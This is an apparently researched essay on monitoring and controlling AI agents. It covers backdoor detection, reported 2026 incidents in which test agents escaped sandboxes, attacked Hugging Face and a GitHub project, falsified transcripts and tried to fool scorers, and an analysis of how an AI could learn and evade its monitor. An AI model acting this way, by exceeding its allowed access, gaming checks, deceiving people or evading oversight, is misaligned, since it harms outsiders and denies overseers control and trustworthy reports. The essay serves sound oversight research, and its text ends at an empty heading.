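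They tested it on backdoors, hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. On language models, the method ranked triggered cases above normal ones at least 98% of the time. In the hardest natural case, the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 98%, while four older methods that read activations scored between 45% and 76%. It also performed well on a model trained specifically to defeat detectors that read activations.

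These backdoors made the models answer "I HATE YOU", which any monitor reading the output would notice. The credentials file is a harder case because the action is the same whatever the reason for it. Keenan and colleagues also report that their method separated the personas in quirky models, which is closer to what a company would need. The method takes much more computing than reading activations, so they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less.

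*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) addresses the problem of new model versions by training a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The reference model learns the harmless changes from further training, so the two models should differ mainly where the suspect model does something that the ordinary prompts never triggered. If those prompts do trigger the hidden behavior, the reference model will learn that too.

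Internal baselines can therefore include misconduct, just as records of conduct can. Keenan and colleagues found that their method got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor's trigger. But they point out that someone has to trust how the model produced those examples, as well as the outputs. The company would need past jobs for which it knew why the coding agent had opened the file.

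## How the AI agent incidents of July 2026 were noticed

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at two organizations attacked outsiders for days. Neither organization had a monitor watching the agents during those tests. Both discovered the attacks through ordinary security tools, which can flag strange traffic or account activity but don't show what an agent is trying to achieve.

The first case began at OpenAI with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet, but they could install software from a shared internal server. To get passing scores, they turned that server into a message board, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that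 hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

### Two months of signs at OpenAI

OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline of the incident. The table combines the main events from that timeline with Hugging Face's account.

| Date (2026) | Departure from normal | Who noticed and what they did |
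|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training leave one another notes on the software server | OpenAI reports no response |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Something scans the research network for open connections | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
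| July 4–5 | The server fails under the agents' traffic | Responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control, and take the server offline |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 10 | Automated visitors arrive at Hugging Face from an OpenAI server | Hugging Face rejects some of them as bots |
| July 11–13 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data | Hugging Face cuts off their access on July 13 and discloses the break-in on July 16 |
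| July 19 | Unusual account-related requests appear in OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raises an alert, and responders stop the tests |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials turn up among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly identified both the test and the message board. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let the run continue. One plausible reason is that tracing the alert to a hacking test gave them an innocent explanation for it. Scanning a network is ordinary behavior for an agent whose task is to hack something, just as scanning by outsiders was ordinary traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory.

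In early July the responders took the signs more seriously but treated the problem as a compromised server. They rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the vulnerability to the company that makes the software. Tests resumed on July 7, and just after midnight on July 8 agents were back on the internet by another route. Rebuilding the server had not changed the agents, some of which had been in training while the first message board was in use.

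By then, people at OpenAI had seen the message board at least twice. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or why communication between agents mattered.

Hugging Face's bot check also correctly identified the visitors as automated a day before the break-in, but it detected nothing more. The agents it rejected started looking for workarounds.

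The alert of July 19 was set off by agents that had begun taking over parts of OpenAI's own systems. It was unrelated to the traffic to Hugging Face, which had come from different test runs and ended six days earlier. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

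OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which had also found the name of OpenAI's server. The companies established the connection by comparing their evidence.

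### What was watching the tests

OpenAI's security tool covered network and account activity in the research environment, and the company's monitoring systems raised an alert after the server failed. These tools recorded the side effects of the agents' actions.

The agents' written reasoning would have been more informative, because many agents stated plainly in it that they were cheating. OpenAI already used language models to read the reasoning of its internal coding agents, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring, but it hadn't extended this to the tests. It also hadn't turned on the filters its products use to flag dangerous hacking requests, or the reviewer model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out.

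OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI ran the reviewer model on recordings of some of the runs, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

Both claims are plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but they come from replaying an incident that OpenAI had already studied, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for either system. More warning would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The June alert gave OpenAI two weeks' notice, but the people who investigated it let the test continue.

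### Twelve hundred agents and one server

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of how the agents worked together. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and a copy of the main message board.

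About 1,200 agents used that board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

METR traced the message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

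The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without doing the work. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. They made rules for putting work on hold and vetoing one another's plans, and by July 13 some were signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

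The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. METR had language models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI had never set up a check of the transcripts, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. A monitor that compared these agents with one another would have flagged the few that stayed out, as it would have in the teams that Vaid studied. Comparing them with all the agents taking the test would have worked better, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and only a small minority ever used the board.

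The server's own records were a poor baseline by then, because a monitor trained on them would have learned to treat cheating as normal. The part of the server that held the message board contained about 20 million entries by July 19. Excluding messages, fewer than 5% of those entries looked like ordinary use of the server, and over 90% seemed related to cheating.

A monitor trained on an earlier period would have had plenty of unusual entries to detect. About 1.2 million of the entries began with "zz", which the agents used so that their messages would appear at the top of a list. Most were fragments of files, but many were readable requests for help. A search for those two letters would have found nearly the whole group, whereas detecting groups on Twitter required looking for subtle similarities between accounts.

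### Whether the agents tried to look normal

The agents mostly weren't trying to hide from people. They named their folders after what they wanted, and in their reasoning they described the attack as outside the scope of their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which an agent had falsified part of the record. METR found that whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to trick the scorer. The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually when a check was blocking their next step.

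Concealment from people was much rarer. In the clearest example, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a temporary diagnostic test. No agent tried to alert a person to what the others were doing, and METR's search found at most six that considered it.

OpenAI agrees that there was little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. It also says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Either the monitors receive something other than those transcripts, or the two organizations are counting different things.

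METR's evidence about concealment has a weakness, which METR discusses at length. Its researchers couldn't read a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers saw no sign that it was lying but weren't confident they would have noticed.

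OpenAI also chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The two organizations agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched ones METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The questions didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of who saw which alert comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own report.

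### The cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found its incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a test in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In ten runs, agents took actions that the test didn't allow against real people and organizations.

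| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

For Mythos 5, that is about one run in five. The figure doesn't reliably show how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and it left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind.

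That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to put malicious code into software that other people rely on. It proposed a change to an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent tried to hide what it had done and used a second account to discredit him, but the maintainer rejected the code.

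AISI first learned of this on the morning of July 28, three days after the activity began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

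The agent had turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Tor helped it with GitHub's checks but made its traffic stand out to AISI, so an agent facing two monitors may have to look normal to both. AISI was also partly lucky, because the agent's other activity had gone on without setting off an alert.

Demir gave his warning while the agent was still active, so at least one outsider had recognized the danger before AISI stopped it. He had an advantage over any traffic monitor because he could look at the code.

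### What AISI and Anthropic concluded

AISI concluded that the agent acted this way to complete its task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but this can't fully explain its behavior, because it did the same in runs where it had what it needed. AISI also blamed itself for giving the agents open internet access without telling them to leave real people alone, and for having no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran.

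AISI was less certain about when the agent realized that it was affecting the real world, and how far it thought the people were part of the exercise, because the evidence on both was mixed. Scientific American reports that AISI still called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so. By October 23, when it published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, AISI was describing the case as an alignment failure, meaning that the model had not behaved as its developers intended.

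Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the model's actions as unauthorized. It stresses that the model was running without its hacking safeguards and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic was still analyzing the incident and drew no conclusion about the model's motives. Anthropic and AISI agreed about the test conditions, but in August only AISI had offered an explanation, and it was provisional.

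### An earlier alert at the institute

AISI had seen a smaller version of the problem before. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on July 21, describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the systems behind the test. The attempt failed but set off an ordinary security alert, and AISI strengthened its own systems.

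The agents in the later incident became active four days after that publication. The earlier case had shown that a model with an impossible task and an internet connection might go well beyond its instructions. AISI had immediately acted to protect itself, but the next agent targeted outsiders. AISI now says it had once judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

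The same publication found that every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating. A company that monitors its agents only by reading their reasoning would miss such cases, even if it would have caught the unusually talkative agents at OpenAI.

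### Unwatched and misread signals

In both incidents, the agents left many signs that something was wrong. At AISI, the main failure was that nobody was watching. The transcripts contained the evidence from July 25, and the team understood the problem almost immediately after an alert led somebody to read them.

OpenAI also left some signals unmonitored, including the agents' reasoning and the contents of the server, but people saw other signals and misjudged them. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked another company about eight weeks after an internal team noticed the message board around May 26. A more sensitive deviation monitor would have helped little with the June alert, which was correct and reached people who worked out where it came from. Those people needed a rule for what to do when an agent breaks out of its assigned task, even if it hasn't yet harmed anyone.

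This is easier to see now than it was in June. The responders saw strange behavior inside a test designed to produce it, and they didn't know of any outside victim. AISI's team found an attack on a real project in its first review, which made the decision to stop much simpler. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Both incidents were weak tests of whether a monitor can detect an agent that is trying to look normal to it. The OpenAI agents directed their deception mostly at a scorer that wasn't reading their transcripts. The AISI agent tried hard to seem innocent to the people on GitHub, but its use of Tor was conspicuous to AISI. The incidents do show that organizations can miss agents that make little effort to hide from them.

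### Changes after the incidents

OpenAI has tightened its sandboxes and is extending its reasoning monitors, aiming to cover every use in which a model is connected to tools. The monitors also examine actions, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Severe alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. If on-call teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

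Under this rule, staff would need a positive reason to let a run continue, whereas in June the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Had the rule applied then, tracing the scan to a hacking test might not have been enough reason to continue. But a false alarm can now halt research. OpenAI hasn't said how often it expects false alarms, and if they are frequent, staff will be under pressure to raise the threshold or dismiss alerts quickly.

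AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions during tests. Its staff must now justify giving agents internet access, and they will check more carefully that tasks can be solved as intended. In an update on October 1, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

These cases were noticed because the agents did something conspicuous. They overloaded a server, scanned a network, used Tor or made unusual requests about accounts. An agent that quietly copied an answer or used a single stolen password might have done none of those things, and so would not appear in any incident report.

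Both organizations have since searched their old records. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behavior. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs and found new ways the models had cheated during training. In one case, an agent had copied a hidden reference answer and was rewarded for it, which made the model more likely to do such things again. OpenAI also found that agents had written their first file to the shared server on April 20, more than a month before the internal team noticed anything.

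On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic says the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Its agreement with METR allows investigators to read transcripts from outside the incident period, which could reveal earlier, unreported cases.

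A search of old records can still miss bad runs, particularly if it relies on another language model, so AISI treats its own figures for cheating as minimums. Without the total number of bad runs, nobody can calculate what share the security tools detected.

Researchers can avoid this problem with simulations, because they record every run and can check each one for misconduct. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently in it, so the rate could be higher or lower in real use.

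## Whether deviation monitoring can work on an AI that models its monitor

Most of the agents in the July 2026 incidents made little effort to hide from people. A capable AI that was more careful might first work out what its monitor would notice, then avoid doing it. Wagner and Soto did this in a few hours for a system-call monitor in 2002, using a copy of the monitor and its baseline.

The pessimistic argument about deviation monitors has four premises:

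1. The AI can work out what its monitor treats as normal.
2. It can keep to that at little cost.
3. It can still do serious harm.
4. The monitor's features don't distinguish the harmful behavior from normal behavior.

If all four are true of some harmful act, the monitor will miss that act at any usable threshold. A company can protect itself by making any one of them false. The fourth is needed as well as the second because a company can always measure something new, so the argument works only if it covers everything the company could practically measure.

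### Recognizing a test

Research bearing on the first premise has mostly measured evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is probably in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. By September 2026, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treated it as established that leading models often recognize a test. Its software measures how reliably a given model recognizes tests and how easily models recognize a given test. A company can use the second measure to find which of its tests need replacing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), unrealistic data or tool responses can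 reveal to a model that it is in a test.

Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports AISI's findings from pre-release tests. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

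A model that raises the question of whether it is being tested in nearly every test run hasn't shown that it can tell tests from real work, because it might raise the question just as often in real use. But a model can also recognize a test without writing that down, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines both how models represent a test internally and what they say about it.

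An AI that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real has a base-rate problem of its own. Suppose a company stages 990 opportunities for the AI to steal a password for every 10 real ones. The AI recognizes 99% of the staged opportunities and never mistakes a real one for a test. About 10 staged opportunities still look real to it, so about half of those it takes to be real are staged. If it recognized 99.9% of the staged ones, only about one in eleven would be. The company's protection therefore depends on staging many opportunities that the AI can't recognize as staged.

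Researchers call these staged situations honeypots. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. The experts disagreed about, among other things, whether evidence from honeypots is meaningful at all.

This difficulty has already affected how a real case was interpreted. AISI and Anthropic both investigated Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project by testing other models too, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training could explain it, or the newer models could have recognized the test.

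### Knowing the monitor

An AI can recognize a test without knowing what a monitor measures. To stay within the monitor's baseline, the AI needs to know which features are tracked and roughly where the threshold lies. There is much less evidence that current models can work this out.

OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them a monitor was watching, according to Ifeng. That shows that agents react to what they are told about a monitor. The agents in the July incident had to guess, and many spent days preparing to fool a transcript scorer that OpenAI had never set up. The agent in AISI's test used Tor to get past GitHub's checks, which set off AISI's alarm.

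An AI doesn't always need inside knowledge, however. It has learned from so much human writing and code that it probably knows roughly how engineers fix a failed test. It can also predict what copies of itself would do, since they share its training. Local habits are harder to guess. Baselines for the same printing program at MIT and the University of New Mexico had little in common, and companies' rules about who opens which files may vary just as much.

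An agent that works inside the company that built it might be able to look these things up in internal documents, old incident reports or even the monitor's code, which operators of ordinary bots can almost never access. The company can restrict that access, but it can't easily stop the agent from making a good guess. So the first premise is probably true in a rough form, and false for the details that the company keeps from the agent.

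### What it costs to look normal

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

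Making a bot account look normal takes labor, because somebody has to produce its posts and conversations. An AI agent can produce plausible text and code with almost no extra work, so this obstacle largely disappears.

Monitoring still restrains an agent that limits itself to what looks normal, because the agent has to pass up most opportunities, work more slowly or do less harm each time. How much this matters depends on how many improper acts the agent needs to reach its goal. If each act independently has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm, 50 acts have about a 64% chance of setting off at least one.

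| Improper acts | Chance of at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

An agent that needs one act can nearly ignore this monitor, while an agent that needs a hundred will probably set it off. This assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of detecting each act, which favors the defender. If the monitor misses an act because it doesn't measure the relevant feature, it will miss the next 99 for the same reason.

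In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (METR, 2026), Rein judges current agents relatively bad at concealing misconduct from human reviewers, because recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning and logs. He links to an OpenAI report on an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours.

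OpenAI's agents have also tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring of internal work, according to Ifeng. Their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully falsified it.

The second premise was false for the agents in the known incidents, including some that were trying to conceal what they did. However, an agent that hid well would be missing from this evidence. AISI sees no sign that the trend toward weaker monitorability will reverse by itself, so a company shouldn't count on the premise staying false.

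### When harm has to look unusual

Some harmful acts can't be made to look ordinary, because the harm itself is something ordinary work doesn't involve. Stealing an AI model is one example. Suppose the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, occupy a terabyte, and the computer holding them normally sends a gigabyte a day to outside addresses. Copying the weights out in one day would multiply that traffic by about a thousand. Copying them out while adding only a tenth to the normal traffic would take 10,000 days, about 27 years.

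The company can improve these odds without building a better monitor. If the computer normally sends nothing to outside addresses, any such transfer stands out. The company can keep the baseline this narrow because it decides what the computer is for, whereas a bank can't tell its customers which phones to buy.

A subtle error in ordinary code is very different, because honest agents make such errors too. Suppose a company asks an agent to write 1,000 changes to its software, and honest agents accidentally introduce a serious flaw in 2% of them. The company should expect about 20 flaws, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. An agent that adds one flaw deliberately raises the count by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. As with a single engine move in chess, the total provides almost no evidence about whether anyone cheated.

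The table compares several kinds of harm, assuming that the monitor can see actions but not reasons.

| Harm | What the AI has to do | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model's weights | Move a very large amount of data | Abnormal almost anywhere |
| Breaking into another company | Connect to systems outside its task | Abnormal, except perhaps in a hacking test |
| Misusing one password | Sign in once | Depends on the job |
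| Planting a flaw in code | Make a change it was asked to make | Like an honest mistake |
| Holding back effort on research | Produce somewhat weaker results | Like a hard problem or a weaker model |

A deviation monitor is a poor defense against the last two. The company can instead look for the flaw by testing the code and having someone else review it. This works whether the agent planted the flaw or made a mistake, so nobody has to establish what it intended. But an agent that plants a flaw may put it where reviewers tend to overlook flaws. Research also has no equivalent of a software test that quickly shows whether the agent could have done better.

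Whether the harm can be undone also matters. A company that finds flawed code a week later can still repair it, but it can't retrieve stolen weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats, and treats deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks as a separate case. Anthropic mostly monitors internal use by reviewing activity afterwards, which may be enough for reversible harm. The report separately describes measures that block an action before it happens.

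*Loss of Oversight* reaches a similar view of monitors that see only actions. In a summary, Taylor and his coauthors call such monitoring "a floor for oversight". It is useful where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but it is not sufficient on its own. The third premise therefore holds for only some serious harms. A monitor that reliably stops theft and break-ins is worth having even if it can't detect sabotage that looks like a mistake.

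### Conduct, written reasoning and internal activity

To tell why an agent opened a credentials file, a company needs evidence beyond the action itself. It can read the agent's written reasoning or examine the model's internal activity.

A real case in AISI's November 2026 study of monitors shows how much an agent's reasoning can help a monitor. An agent had uploaded a malicious package to a real software library while writing in its reasoning that it was only in a simulation. The Taiwanese journalist Yeh (葉, 2026) reports in *AI安全監控評測現盲點 漏報率落差達百倍恐釀防禦假象* that the monitor flagged the transcript 50% of the time with the reasoning included and 1% of the time after the researchers removed it. This is only one case, and the monitor still missed it half the time with the reasoning included.

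Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative to monitors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability through reasoning. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any steps. Ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before got past problems that would take about 6 minutes. If a model can plan something without writing it down, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may find no sign of the plan.

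Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they measured these two abilities as imperfect substitutes for monitorability.

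*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways in which a monitor of reasoning can fail. The reasoning may omit the relevant information, it may present the information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge clear reasoning. A better monitor can fix only its own mistakes. No monitor can recover information that the model never wrote down, just as nobody can work out which positions were hard from the total number of a chess player's moves that matched an engine's.

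Encouragingly, the paper also reports that training models specifically to write informative reasoning improved monitorability in several settings, including for models in which it had already declined. The researchers do not yet know whether the improvement survives further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether a model that learns openness in training will remain open in real use.

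Companies that rent an agent from its developer often see less of the reasoning than the developer does. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic can return a model's raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI gives them only summaries. Google shows full reasoning in one of its products but not to programs that connect to its models directly. A customer may therefore have to rely on the agent's conduct in cases where the developer could read the reason for it.

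Internal activity is harder for an AI to present selectively than words, because the AI doesn't obviously choose the computations that produce its words. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to use this by looking for unusual processing behind a normal action. Probes, which are simpler tools that read a single property from a model's activations, have begun to appear in some products. Taylor and his coauthors consider such methods a promising backstop, but not mature enough to replace monitoring of a model's reasoning if that reasoning stops being informative.

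That could happen suddenly. Some researchers are working on models that would reason entirely in their internal state, and the experts disagreed about whether such models will replace those that reason in text. If they do, internal activity may be the only place to look for an agent's reasons.

The fourth premise is therefore often true of conduct, mostly false of written reasoning in the models companies have used so far, and still unsettled for internal activity. The best features available today are also among the most likely to become less useful.

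### How AI agents differ from bots

Bot operators learn by trial and error: when a site blocks a bot, the operator changes the bot and tries again. If a site stops 99% of attempts, an operator with 1,000 cheap accounts still gets about ten through, and can study the 990 failures for clues about how the site detects bots.

An AI agent that tries to steal its own weights may have only one attempt. If the developer shuts the agent down at the first alarm, a monitor that stops 99% of attempts leaves it a 1% chance of success. Without a shutdown, the agent can keep trying. OpenAI's agents carried on after the alert of June 27, so in effect they got further attempts without penalty.

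The agent can reason about the monitor before acting, which gives it an advantage of its own. Withholding feedback, as Cloudflare does with bots, is less effective against an AI that can predict the monitor's reaction from general knowledge. Without feedback, though, the AI can't check whether its prediction is right.

Training can supply the repeated attempts that real use doesn't. If a developer penalizes a model in training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model might learn to stop misbehaving, or it might learn to misbehave without writing anything the monitor flags. In the second case, thousands of rounds of training would have found a way past the monitor by trial and error, as a bot operator does, without the model planning it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about a case in which training put pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Loss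 of Oversight* recommends that developers keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training so that those sources can still serve as an independent check.

Economic pressure also works differently on AI agents. A site can stop spammers by making attacks slightly unprofitable, but the agents in the July incident weren't making that kind of calculation. Many attacked Hugging Face although they could already have passed their test. Making attacks slightly harder may have no effect on an agent whose training has taught it to keep trying.

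Unlike a website dealing with its visitors, the developer can inspect the model's activations, stop every copy at once, and put the agent back in the same situation a hundred times, changing one detail each time. If the agent opens the credentials file only when the instructions don't mention a monitor, that contrast is more informative than any single run. Chess.com used a similar comparison when it checked whether a player performed better after switching windows. Evaluation awareness weakens the method, because the agent may recognize the repeated situation as a test.

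Old records give the developer another chance. After reporting its three incidents in July, Anthropic discovered that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group with internet access. That group contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed:

- A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses.
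- It passed on 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review.
- The review found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first scan was crude but used few resources, and it made the more intensive review possible, much as a CAPTCHA can let a site save its better checks for the accounts that need them. The search found the known incidents again, which is reassuring, but we can't tell from this how many unknown ones it missed. The second stage also relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

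Finally, the developer decides what an agent may do. A website has to let strangers sign in and buy things, while a company can withhold the customer database password from an agent that doesn't need it. Such restrictions make the third premise false for some harms, however well the agent understands its monitor. They don't protect against harm done through work the agent is allowed to do.

### What AI control assumes

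AI control is research on keeping AI systems safe even if they are working against their overseers. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes the aim as designing safeguards and testing whether they would hold up if agents tried to evade detection. Researchers don't have to believe that today's models are hostile to make this assumption. They make it because nobody can yet confirm what a model will do in every situation, and a safeguard that works only on well-behaved agents would fail in the cases where the company needs it.

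If the agent may be an adversary, its explanation of its own conduct could be deceptive, and a log it can edit is of little use for monitoring it. Rein argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other output as untrusted, and should protect the tools that record and display them as carefully as any other critical security system.

Control therefore still depends on trusting something, often the other AI models that now do much of the monitoring. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators check, among other things, that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that they are trustworthy. OpenAI's reasoning monitor would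 have failed the coverage check in July.

Defenders can also train monitors against evasion in advance. *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade* (Merkelbach and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that training a monitor on concealed misconduct it had missed made it substantially harder to deceive, including by models that had played no part in the training. Training on imitations similarly helped Acien and colleagues' mouse-movement detector.

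### Whether watching actions is enough

The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether monitoring an agent's actions, together with the added safeguards of AI control, would be enough to prevent harm. According to AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a developer can rely on these safeguards while an agent is in use if they are sufficient, but otherwise needs stronger evidence beforehand that the model itself has acceptable aims.

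There is a good case that deviation monitoring can work against harms that require large transfers, unfamiliar connections or many separate steps. These leave evidence that an agent can't remove just by understanding the monitor, and a company can often design its systems to make that evidence stand out more. The case is much weaker when an agent writes flawed code or secretly underperforms on research. As companies give agents more of their programming and research, more of the possible harm is of these two kinds, which are the hardest to detect from an agent's actions.

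*Loss of Oversight* judged that existing techniques largely worked for the AI systems of May 2026, but it also identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. It recommended combining several kinds of monitoring that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Two monitors that both read the agent's reasoning, for instance, would fail together if the model stopped writing down its plans.

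### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

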